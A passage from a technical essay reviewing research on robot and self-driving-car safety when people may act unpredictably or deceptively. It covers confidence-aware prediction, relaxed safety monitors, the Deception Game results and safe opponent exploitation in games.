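The method also assumes that people take no notice of the robot. That is cautious with someone who would have stepped aside, but it gives little protection from someone who wants to hit the robot, because a β of zero describes a person who acts at random. In the merging game, a random driver yields half the time, while a hostile one may never yield. Someone chasing the robot would take ten steps in a row towards it, but the chance of that is about one in a million for a walker who chooses randomly among four directions at each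 step. The planner also limited the quadcopter to 0.25 metres per second, about a quarter of the assumed walking speed, so it could hardly have escaped.

A robot can avoid this problem by using the model only to decide which actions a person might take, then preparing for the worst of them. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, applies this idea to people walking towards a goal, using the model only to rule out completely unlikely actions. Tian and colleagues, including Bajcsy, built the same idea into a safety monitor for cars.

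### Is the driver leading or following?

Tian and colleagues start with two models of the driver. The *follower* is the familiar best responder, and the *leader* is a strategic person. Both are noisily rational:

follower: P(**u**_H) ∝ exp(β × *R*_H(*x*⁰, **u**_H, **u**_R))

leader: P(**u**_H) ∝ exp(β × *R*_H(*x*⁰, **u**_H, **u**_R\*(**u**_H)))

The robot holds a joint belief over the role and β, and updates it from the last two seconds of driving. The merging game shows why the robot needs both. Suppose it has started to merge and gives equal probability to four combinations of role and β. A follower compares a payoff of 1 for yielding with −10 for continuing. A leader expects the robot to back off if they continue, so they compare 1 for yielding with 3 for continuing.

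| Type of driver | Chance that they continue | Belief after the driver continues | Belief after the driver yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follower, β = 0.1 | 25% | 15% | 32% |
| Follower, β = 1 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 43% |
| Leader, β = 0.1 | 55% | 33% | 19% |
| Leader, β = 1 | 88% | 52% | 5% |

A robot that considered only followers would conclude that its model was failing when a driver kept going. When it considers both leaders and followers, it assigns an 85% probability to the driver being a leader, whose behaviour it can predict fairly well. Its model therefore accounts for a driver who refuses to give way because the robot will back off.

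The robot then uses this belief to shrink the unsafe set. It generates a range of paths the driver might take and computes the probability of each, averaged over both roles and the three values of β that Tian and colleagues used (0.1, 1 and 20). It drops any path with a probability of 0.001 or less. The hardest acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths become the driver's limits in the reachability calculation. That calculation is too slow to run on the road, so the researchers computed unsafe sets for many limits in advance, and the robot looks up the right one.

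In the example of joining a lane, suppose the robot can rule out the driver speeding up. The worst case is now a driver who holds their speed, and the gap the robot needs falls from 12 metres to 6. If it is also confident that the driver will brake by at least 2 metres per second every second, it needs only 3.1 metres.

When neither role fits, the belief moves to low values of β and the predicted probabilities become nearly equal. With 500 possible paths, each would have a probability of about 0.002, so the robot would keep them all. The driver's limits widen to whatever the car can physically do, and the robot again needs 12 metres.

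### How well the relaxed monitor worked

Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with the full worst-case version in simulation, using three types of driver: a rational one, a rational one with more noise, and one that held the same acceleration and steering throughout, as a distracted driver might. Neither monitor allowed a collision in any of the 20 encounters covered by each row of the table.

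| Scenario and driver | Time steps with override, full worst case | Time steps with override, relaxed | Gain in the robot's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundabout, rational | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8% | 7.3% | 18% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1% | 41.7% | 0.1% |
| Highway, rational | 28.3% | 9.2% | 24% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2% | 17.4% | 15% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8% | 62.3% | 0.1% |

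The monitor was less strict with drivers it could predict, but almost as strict as the full version with the others. It also had to compensate for the robot's planner, whose human model was partly wrong because it assumed throughout that the driver was a follower.

Removing either part of the belief made the results worse. Without β, the robot trusted the two roles completely and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. Without the roles, it used a model in which drivers ignore the robot. Rational drivers do react to the robot, so the model fitted them badly and the robot's confidence in it stayed low. There were no collisions, but the monitor intervened in 24.7% of time steps, about as often as in the full worst-case version.

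The researchers also replayed 200 encounters between pairs of cars from recorded traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The relaxed monitor flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe than the full version. It still flagged some that human drivers had got through, as did a version given the actual limits of the other driver's acceleration and steering over the next two seconds. People evidently drive through positions from which another driver could force a crash, and trust one another not to. Neither car in a replay can react to an intervention, so the test shows when the monitor would have stepped in but not what would have happened next.

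The simulations are stronger evidence about efficiency than about safety. If the relaxed monitor let one encounter in 40 end in a crash, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 120 simulated encounters without one. The simulations also included no drivers who tried to hit the robot.

The relaxed guarantee holds only if the driver's next actions stay within the limits the robot currently considers plausible. Suppose the robot has merged with a gap of just over 6 metres, and the driver, who may have fitted the model perfectly until then, accelerates as hard as possible. The driver hits the robot after about 1.1 seconds, even if the robot also accelerates as hard as it can. The robot may notice that the model no longer fits and restore the 12-metre requirement, but by then it is inside the unsafe set.

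Bajcsy worked out how fast a robot could detect such a change in a different setting, with a pedestrian in a bookshop. The minimum time the robot would need to learn that its model didn't cover the pedestrian ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. That delay is often safe for a robot moving at walking pace, but it may be too long for a car in a tight merge.

### Other ways to relax the worst case

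In *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Fernandez and colleagues use an ordinary prediction of pedestrians for most of the robot's plan and switch to the worst case only where a collision could follow immediately. Their planner had no collisions and avoided 55% of the unexpected stops made by a planner that assumed everyone would share the work of avoiding each other. Their planner does assume that people lose interest in the robot once they have passed it. Lo and colleagues note that adversarial people may come back for another try, and their work doesn't cover such people.

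Faster computing shortens the time a robot spends acting on an outdated prediction. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's goal and β together, then simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 0.008 seconds. That is 300 times faster than a plain Python version on an ordinary processor, but only about 29 times faster than a compiled version on the same ordinary processor.

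Lu and colleagues then had a real robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people in it. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. They fixed this by having it assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. This assumption is reasonable for shoppers looking at a shelf, but a child waiting to jump out in front of the robot would violate it. They offer no guarantee against collisions, and they report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not matching the model.

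Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, replace the worst case with a margin based on past prediction errors. They start with a *control barrier function* *h*, which is positive when the robot is far enough from the person. In their version, *h* is the squared distance between the two minus the square of a one-metre safety radius. The robot may take an action only if

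predicted rate of change of *h* + *h* ≥ margin

so the closer it gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. The rate of change depends on the person's next movement, which the robot has to predict. *Conformal risk control* compares earlier predictions with what people then did, and picks the smallest margin that keeps the average excess error below a chosen level. A neural network then adjusts the margin to the situation as the robot moves. Gonzales and colleagues simulated a head-on meeting with one person and a walk through a crowd:

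| Margin | Collisions, head-on | Reached the goal, head-on | Collisions, crowd | Reached the goal, crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gives a much better balance than either alternative, but its guarantee covers only one time step at a time, and a head-on run had 80 steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being safe, a robot would get through all 80 safely only 45% of the time. In simulation, the robot with the adjusted margin broke its safety constraint in 15% of the head-on runs and 53% of the crowd runs, usually without a collision. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed its 99% target because the network's margins are imperfect.

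Their guarantee also requires people to behave much as they did in the data used to set the margin. The model of the crowd's behaviour came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. People may behave quite differently once they learn that the robot always stops, and the researchers expect performance to suffer if they do.

### A person who walks straight at the robot

Few of these studies include anyone who is trying to cause trouble. *SM2ITH* (D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues, 2025) does, using a mobile manipulator, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot's planner assumes that people adjust to the robot's movements and that each person chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the one they want. The paper compares this planner with one that treats people as obstacles moving at a constant velocity.

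In the test, a person walked straight towards the robot to make it retreat. Both planners began by backing the robot away. As the person came closer, the constant-velocity planner kept the robot retreating, while the interactive planner planned for it to carry on to its target because it predicted that the person would move aside.

This makes it harder for people to force the robot to yield, which is useful given what happens to robots that always back off. But it assumes that the person will give way, which is a poor assumption about someone walking straight at a robot. D'Orazio and colleagues report the test only as a qualitative demonstration, with no collision rate, so the test doesn't establish how the robot would fare with people who refuse to move.

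The planner has a safety constraint, again based on a control barrier function, but it applies the constraint to the person's predicted positions. If it wrongly predicts that the person will step aside, the constraint is wrong too. A separate worst-case monitor would not have that error. However, the robot in this test had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, so it could not have outrun someone determined to walk into it.

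## People who mislead the robot about what they will do

A robot that relaxes its precautions when a person fits its model has to judge the fit from the person's behavior. Someone who understands this can act as the model predicts until the robot relies on them to keep doing so. They can also depart from the model on purpose, so that the robot gives up a move it could have made safely.

### A signal that anyone can copy

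Suppose a robot in the merging game knows from experience that 70% of drivers will yield if it merges and 30% will not. If it waits, both kinds of driver go past and it gets 1. If it merges, it gets 3 from a driver who yields and −10 from one who doesn't. With *p* as the chance of yielding, merging is better when

3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* > 11/13, or about 0.85

At 0.7 the robot should wait, but it can watch how the driver approaches before it decides. Say that 80% of the drivers who will yield ease off the accelerator first, and only 20% of the others do. If this driver eases off, the robot updates its belief:

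chance of yielding = (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

So the robot merges. If the driver doesn't ease off, the belief falls to 0.37 and the robot waits. Reading the signal raises the robot's average payoff from 1 to 1.46, although 6% of encounters now end in a crash.

If drivers who won't yield start easing off as often as those who will, a driver who eases off has only a 0.7 chance of yielding. The robot still calculates 0.90 because it assumes that only 20% of drivers who won't yield ease off, a figure that came from drivers who weren't trying to mislead it. It therefore merges and earns −0.9 on average, where waiting would have earned 1. The cars crash in 24% of all encounters.

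A small share of deceptive drivers is enough to make easing off an unreliable sign that a driver will yield. Merging after a driver eases off stops being worthwhile once the drivers who won't yield ease off more than 34% of the time. That happens if just under a quarter of them, or about 7% of all drivers, imitate the drivers who will yield.

### Feigned aggression and feigned courtesy

A self-interested driver wants the robot to wait, because the driver then gets 3 instead of 1. So a driver who would yield to a merge has a reason to look as if they wouldn't, for example by speeding up early. If every driver does this, the robot always waits and gets 1. This avoids crashes, but the robot loses the benefit of reading the signal.

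A hostile driver who wants a collision has to do the opposite and feign courtesy, which takes more hostility than refusing to brake. If *h* is the weight a driver puts on the robot's losses, a driver with *h* above 0.85 will drive into a robot that has already merged. But a driver gets 3 − *h* by passing a waiting robot and −10 + 10*h* from a crash, so luring the robot into merging is better for the driver only if *h* is above 13/11, or about 1.18. Making the crash worse for both sides equally moves this threshold closer to 1 but never below it. The driver must therefore put more weight on the robot's loss than on their own, or gain something else from the crash, such as insurance money from staging it.

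People are therefore more tempted to trick the robot into waiting than to lure it into danger, which requires an unusual motive. A designer still has to consider both, because one successful lure does the robot far more harm than one unnecessary wait.

If hostile drivers ease off too often, a robot that keeps comparing its predictions with what happens will notice the extra crashes and stop relying on the signal, and easing off will then gain the drivers nothing. As a group, they do best if they ease off about 34% of the time, which leaves merging barely worthwhile for the robot. About one encounter in ten then ends in a crash, and the robot gets no more reward on average than if it had always waited.

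Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, found a similar mixture in a game where a defender tries to infer an attacker's secret destination from the attacker's path. In the equilibrium they studied, the defender expects to be deceived and updates its beliefs correctly. The attacker chooses randomly between the shortest path and longer ones, because always taking a detour would reveal the destination as easily as never taking one.

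A robot that doesn't expect deception is easier to exploit. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) studies a zero-sum game in which one player assumes that the other is following an equilibrium policy. The other player knows this and knows what the first has observed. At each step, the deceiver picks the action that is worst for the first player, given what that player currently believes and is about to do. The paper proves that the deceiver never does worse on average by deceiving, and that the deceived player gets at most its guaranteed value. Deception is riskier in traffic, because a crash could also hurt the deceiver.

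### Why a confidence monitor reacts late

The monitors in the previous section become stricter when a person's recent actions no longer fit the model, so someone who plans to break the pattern can delay that change by following the pattern first. In the earlier example, the robot abandoned its merge after the driver sped up twice in a row. If the driver first eases off ten times, the robot's confidence is highest just before the driver starts speeding up, and the same calculation then takes five observations of speeding up to reach the same decision.

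Discounting old observations helps prevent this. Tian and colleagues' monitor uses only the last two seconds of driving, so a driver can't build up trust over a whole journey. But a driver can still mislead the robot by behaving well for those two seconds.

A second problem is how such a monitor looks ahead. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deception Game* that most safety methods treat the robot's information as constant over the period they analyse. If the robot now believes that a driver intends to stay in lane, it works out what is safe as though the driver will intend this throughout. It ignores what it will learn in the next second and whether it will learn it in time to act. This can make the robot too trusting. It can also make the robot too cautious, because a robot that will soon learn what a driver intends may not need to prepare for every possibility now.

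### Including the robot's belief in the safety calculation

Hu, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues treat the robot's belief as part of the state of the game, alongside the positions and speeds. A person's action then both moves the person and changes what the robot believes about them.

The main example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is crossing the road on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up. In the model, a pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 metres per second, but in only one direction. A person moving slowly in that direction could be either.

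The robot doesn't prepare for every action at every moment. It relies on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*: before a person takes an action, the robot must already give a probability of at least ε to some type of person who could take it. The threshold ε is set by the designer. This gives the set of actions that the robot has to prepare for:

*U*(*x*, *b*) = every action available to some type whose probability in the belief *b* is at least ε

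The safety calculation is the backward one from the previous section, with the belief added:

*V*(*x*, *b*) = the smaller of ℓ(*x*) and max over *u*_R of min over *u*_H in *U*(*x*, *b*) of *V*(next *x*, next *b*)

Here ℓ(*x*) is again the clearance between the robot and the person. The full version also requires the robot to reach its destination and allows for errors in its measurements. The person in this calculation is a worst-case opponent who may act to keep the robot unsure, then exploit that uncertainty later. The robot may choose a manoeuvre because it will force the person to reveal their type.

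If the threshold in the merging example is 0.2, the hypothesis rules out the driver accelerating into the gap while the robot gives the type who won't yield a probability below 0.2. After the driver eases off, that probability is only 0.10, so the robot can ignore accelerating into the gap and other actions that only this type would take. One moment of not easing off would raise the probability to 0.30. Some drivers who are going to yield do that too, so it doesn't prove that the driver won't yield, but it does warn the robot. The robot may merge only if it has a safe response ready for such a warning.

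Hu and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid a collision however deceptively the person behaves, as long as the person keeps to the hypothesis and the robot solves the calculation exactly. If the probability of a type the robot has stopped preparing for rises back above ε, the robot prepares for that type again, and the calculation already allows for this.

The hypothesis describes how well the robot draws inferences, and nothing physical stops a person from violating it, as a driver does by easing off and then suddenly flooring the accelerator. Lowering ε protects the robot against more of these surprises, and at zero the robot prepares for every type at all times, which is the full worst case. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the robot's inferences on a large dataset. But if nobody in the dataset was trying to fool the robot, the test is weak evidence about people who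 are.

### What happened in 1,000 trials

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. They compared four policies:

- The **optimistic** policy prepares only for the type it currently thinks most likely.
- The **contingency** policy drops types whose probability is below ε and prepares for the rest.
- The **fully robust** policy prepares for every type throughout.
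- The **Deception Game** policy uses the calculation above, with ε set to 0.2.

Each policy faced the same 1,000 random situations. A failure was a collision or leaving the road.

| Policy | Failures when the hypothesis held | Average time | Failures when the person broke it | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
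| Fully robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the fully robust policy and about a quarter faster. It took only 0.24 seconds longer than the optimistic policy, which failed in one trial out of nine.

In the last two columns, the simulated person could take actions that belonged to types with a probability as low as 0.05. The Deception Game policy then failed 33 times and the contingency policy, a simpler way of hedging, failed 37 times, a difference small enough to be chance. So most of the Deception Game policy's safety advantage disappeared when the person acted in unlikely ways, though it was still slightly faster.

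### Larger tests

The second experiment used a more realistic car and gave the person nine possible destinations in addition to the two types. This made the game 18-dimensional, which is too many dimensions to solve on a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the solution by having a simulated car and a simulated opponent learn against each other. The table shows failures in 1,000 trials, with the share of trials that failed or ran past ten seconds in brackets.

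| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Fully robust | Deception Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceiver who keeps to the hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceiver who may break it | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Attacker who ignores the robot's belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
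| Noisily rational person | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The optimistic policy failed in 5.2% of trials against an attacker who ignored the robot's belief and in 40.7% against one who had learned to manipulate it. This suggests that deception itself causes many of the failures, though the two attackers also trained against different robots.

The Deception Game policy failed in more than a third of trials against the deceiver who could break the hypothesis. The fully robust policy failed much less often but seldom got past the person in time. Its failure rate ranged from 5% to 22% across the four rows, whereas an exact worst-case policy would never fail from a safe start. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds when neural networks approximate the solution.

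They also describe one trial in which the robot started out badly misinformed. It gave a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing and 0.01 to each of the other eight destinations, all below the threshold of 0.05 used here. The person did step into the road, and later reversed direction in a way that contradicted the hypothesis. The optimistic car took no precautions until the last moment and hit them after 6.2 seconds. The contingency car, which had permanently ruled out the true destination, hit them after 6.7 seconds. The fully robust car stopped and never got past, and the Deception Game car slowed down and crossed safely. A single trial can't show how often this would happen, but in this one a planner that relied on the most likely type updated its prediction too late.

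In the third experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the robot's simple belief with Motion Transformer, a large neural network that predicts traffic and was trained on recordings made by the self-driving car company Waymo. At each step, the network produces 64 possible paths for the other car and gives each a probability. An opponent car learned to change these predictions dramatically by departing slightly from its expected path. A robot that just replanned from the latest predictions failed every test against this opponent. The Deception Game robot passed them, partly because it slowed down before the prediction changed. When the other car instead followed a path recorded from an ordinary driver, both robots got across without trouble.

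The tests covered only one intersection. The simulated deceivers also had an advantage that no driver has, because their policies were trained against the robot and took its belief as an input. A person can only guess what the robot believes from how it moves. The failure rates could therefore be too high for real deceivers, or too low if people find tricks that the simulated opponents never tried.

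### Checking whether the robot's inferences can be trusted

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, examined why the learned policy still fails. In this version, the policy serves as a safety monitor, which Hu calls a *safety filter*. Hu tested the filter against a deceptive opponent in the same 18-dimensional game, over 20,000 simulated crossings.

The robot's inference went wrong in 475 crossings, meaning that the deceiver took an action the robot had stopped preparing for. Of these crossings, 338 (71%) ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525.

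Hu's remedy was to train a second network rather than make the filter more cautious everywhere. From the starting positions and beliefs, this network predicts whether the inference will hold for the whole crossing. The network rejected about 5% of starting situations. In those, the robot can hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. Another 20,000 crossings from the accepted situations produced 107 failures, and the inference had gone wrong in 101 of them.

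A statistical method called *conformal prediction* turns these counts into a guarantee. If *k* of *N* independent trials fail, the true failure rate is at most ε′, with confidence 1 − α, when

sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of C(*N*, *i*) × ε′^*i* × (1 − ε′)^(*N* − *i*) ≤ α

The sum is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true rate were ε′. With α set to one in 100,000, Hu could certify the original filter as safe in 97.34% of crossings. Making the filter more cautious raised this figure to 98.7%, and rejecting the doubtful situations raised it to 99.21%.

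These figures hold for the opponent in the trials. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent did, which is plausible, but the guarantee wouldn't cover someone who found a different way to deceive the robot. The guarantee also assumes that the filter's actions don't change how people behave. If people learn which approaches make the filter back off or hand over control, they may start using them, and the 20,000 trials will no longer represent the behavior the robot encounters.

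### Making people show their intentions

A robot can act to gather evidence about a person instead of waiting for it. The planner in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) nudges towards a driver's lane or brakes slightly in front of them to see whether they are paying attention. In simulation, a robot that watched without probing sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa. Probing kept its advantage in a user study, where people either paid attention to the road or used a cellphone. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also found that probing did better than passive learning in simulated driving.

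Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for the places where a probe would be most useful. They call these *critical decision points*, and find them by comparing what a person would do next under each possible goal:

*M*(*s*) = the sum, over every pair of goals, of the difference between the person's likely next actions under the two goals

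*M* is near zero in a corridor, because everyone walks straight on, but it may be large at a crossroads. The robot looks a few moves ahead and prefers plans that advance its own task and bring the person to a state with a large *M*.

In a simulated cooking task with 30 recipes, the robot did this by fetching things that many recipes need, which left the more revealing steps to the person. The team needed 0.7 extra steps per meal, on top of an average of 18.7. With an adapted version of the 2016 probing method, the team needed 7.0 extra steps, because the robot took actions to gain information even when they were useless for the meal.

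The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The autonomous seeker knew the routes the hider might take but not which one the hider was following. Whenever the hider saw the seeker, it made a fixed evasive move and then returned to its route. The seeker learned to exploit this by showing itself so that the hider would flee towards a decision point, then going out of sight and watching which way the hider turned next. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider sooner than a seeker that explored at random or one that simply closed in.

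With physical robots, the seeker's method needed 27 moves on average. Random search took 39 more moves, and closing in took 24 more. But the person controlling the hider was one of the researchers and followed a set route. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally and never change goals during a game. A hider who understood the seeker's method could mislead the seeker by turning the wrong way at the crossroads while it was watching, then doubling back. The hider never tries this, even though the game is competitive.

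### Does probing work on someone who knows about it?

People behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Dragan considers the friendly case, in which the person wants to teach the robot. A teacher doesn't simply do the task well, but exaggerates whatever will make the lesson clear:

teacher: the **u**_H that maximises the robot's new belief in the true θ

The same equation describes a deceiver if a false θ replaces the true one. Dragan doesn't discuss that case, and the 2016 planner would have no defence against it, because it assumes drivers simply best-respond to a probe.

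Research on radar suggests that hiding from a probe can be cheap. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a radar that adapts its signals to its target, and a target that sends interference to find out the radar's limits. The target looks for a budget that would make all the radar's responses the best available, and the *margin* measures how comfortably a budget passes this test. The radar shifts its true budgets just enough to make them hard to identify:

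minimise the sum of (altered budget − true budget)², subject to new margin ≤ (1 − η) × honest margin

At η = 0 the radar hides nothing, and at η = 1 its true budget fails the target's test. In a simulation with 100 probes, small departures from the radar's limits spoiled the target's estimate, though hiding more required larger departures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a related way for a radar to hide its goals by sacrificing a little performance, so that an enemy cannot predict and jam it.

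Drivers don't solve equations like these, but they may not need to, because an attentive driver who ignores the nudge gets 3 instead of 1 if the robot always backs off. To remove the advantage of pretending to be distracted, the robot would have to press on against at least 2 in 13 of the drivers who ignore the nudge, the same threshold as for the threats discussed earlier. But some of those drivers really are distracted, and the probe was supposed to protect them.

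A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from a probe when nobody is being deceptive. In the simulator study *In the driver's mind* (2024), people decided whether to overtake while an automated car approached from the other direction. The oncoming car sped up or slowed down to influence them, but the study found no evidence that this changed what they did. Even braking at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds had no significant effect. The drivers may not have noticed, because the car was far away and the simulator's picture may have been too coarse. A robot that took their lack of reaction as a sign of distraction would have been wrong. An earlier study found that drivers did adapt to an oncoming car at a narrow passage, so the result may depend on distance.

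A probe can still work on someone who expects it if misleading the robot is impossible or would mean giving up something they want. People can hide an ability more easily than they can fake one. For example, a Segway rider can move at walking pace to pass as a pedestrian, but a pedestrian can't move at 8 metres per second.

In one trial of the Deception Game, a simulated person trying to block the car spent the first 4.4 seconds alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, so the car could not tell which they were. The car then turned left. The person moved to cut it off, in a direction a Segway rider could not go, which revealed that they were on foot. They were too slow on foot to get back across in time, so the car turned right and passed in front of them.

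## Using a human model without becoming exploitable

The person in the road could fool the car because the car's plan depended on its model of them. Any robot that acts on a human model has this weakness, but ignoring the model means giving up any benefit from it. Researchers who write programs for poker and simpler games have worked on a compromise since at least 2004. Their programs act on a model of the opponent but limit how much they can lose if the model is wrong or the opponent is manipulating it.

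### What a model earns and what it risks

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does, and 0 is the guaranteed value of the game. Suppose the player has watched the opponent and expects rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against that model, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25.

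The best response is to play paper every round. If the model is right, this earns 0.25 a round, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its worst case falls below the guaranteed value, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

Now suppose the player will accept an exploitability of 0.1. The obvious way to use this allowance is to play paper one time in ten and choose at random otherwise. That earns a tenth of 0.25, or 0.025. The player can do twice as well by taking paper's extra probability entirely from scissors:

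rock 1/3, paper 1/3 + 0.1, scissors 1/3 − 0.1

average against the model = 0.25 × (chance of paper − chance of scissors) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

This strategy loses 0.1 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors and to one who always plays paper. The simple mixture loses 0.1 to scissors but nothing to paper, so it leaves part of its allowance unused.

| Permitted worst-case loss | Best strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Earns against the model | Simple mixture earns |
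| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The player gets two-thirds of the possible gain by taking the first third of the risk. By then the player no longer plays scissors, so any further gain must come from replacing rock with paper, which adds less for the same added risk.

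### Restricted Nash responses

Models of opponents are usually a little wrong, and a best response to a slightly wrong model can do very badly. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling showed this with two-player Texas Hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They modeled each of seven poker programs, typically from five million hands, and computed an approximate best response to each model. All six best responses computed for the other programs lost to a program called A60, even though A60 was so weak that an opponent could win more from it than from a player who folded every hand.

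Their remedy is to solve a modified game. With probability *p* the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise the opponent may play anything. The player's side of the equilibrium of this game is a *restricted Nash response*. When the guaranteed value is 0, as in rock-paper-scissors, it is the strategy that maximises

*p* × (average against the model) − (1 − *p*) × (exploitability)

At *p* = 0 the player ignores the model, and at *p* = 1 the player trusts it completely. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player should choose at random if *p* is below 2/3, play rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time if *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always play paper if *p* is above 8/9. The earlier merging calculation, in which a robot should merge if fewer than one driver in six is hostile, has the same form, with the hostile drivers in place of the free opponent.

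Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. If one did, it would score higher in the formula above, and the player would have chosen it instead. But the player can't always get a chosen level of risk by adjusting *p*. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy jumps from one row of the table to another as *p* changes, and the strategy with a worst-case loss of 0.1 is optimal only at exactly *p* = 2/3, where it ties with others.

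For poker, they chose *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 units a hand in a simplified version of the game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and folding every hand loses 750 units a hand. The table gives winnings in the full game for five of the seven programs. The averages cover matches against eight programs, including the one each response was designed to beat.

| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, average |
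| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The largest loss was 701 units a hand for any best response and 45 for any restricted response. A program that played close to equilibrium and used no model averaged 56. So on average the restricted responses did about as well as the program without a model, and their advantage came against the opponent they were designed for, or one like it.

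Exploitability is also an incomplete measure of a strategy. It doesn't account for how likely the worst case is, and it can correlate poorly with how well a strategy does against a range of actual opponents (Davis, 2015).

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A fixed limit still lets a clever opponent take the permitted loss in every round. At 0.1 a round, that adds up to 100 over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, therefore change the limit after each round:

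new limit = old limit + small allowance + (average payoff against the opponent's actual move − guaranteed value)

The limit shrinks by the amount lost when the opponent exploits the player, and grows when the model is working, so the player can rely on the model more. The allowance in round *t* is 1/*t*, and the player's total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The average loss per round approaches zero as the match goes on.

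McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors programming competition. Fifteen scored significantly higher with it, and none scored significantly lower. A 25th entrant, which played at random, had finished 20th. It could not lose on average, but it won nothing from the weaker programs.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) went further in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, with methods that guarantee at least the value of the game over a match of any length. They had earlier conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking that value, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Their methods keep a running total of *gifts*, which an opponent makes by playing something that isn't a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player starts with no gifts and plays an equilibrium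 strategy, then may take risks up to the total received so far. One version waits until the gifts cover the risk of playing a full best response. Another lets the player risk whatever gifts it has at each round.

The player counts gifts by average payoff, so a lucky win doesn't count as one. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Playing rock every time is an obvious mistake, but a player who chooses at random still averages 0 against it, so the total never rises above zero and the player can never safely start exploiting the opponent. McCracken and Bowling's allowance avoids this problem by permitting a small loss at the start. Gifts would be possible if the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three. An opponent who played it once would give the random player 1 point, enough to cover the risk of playing paper in the next round.

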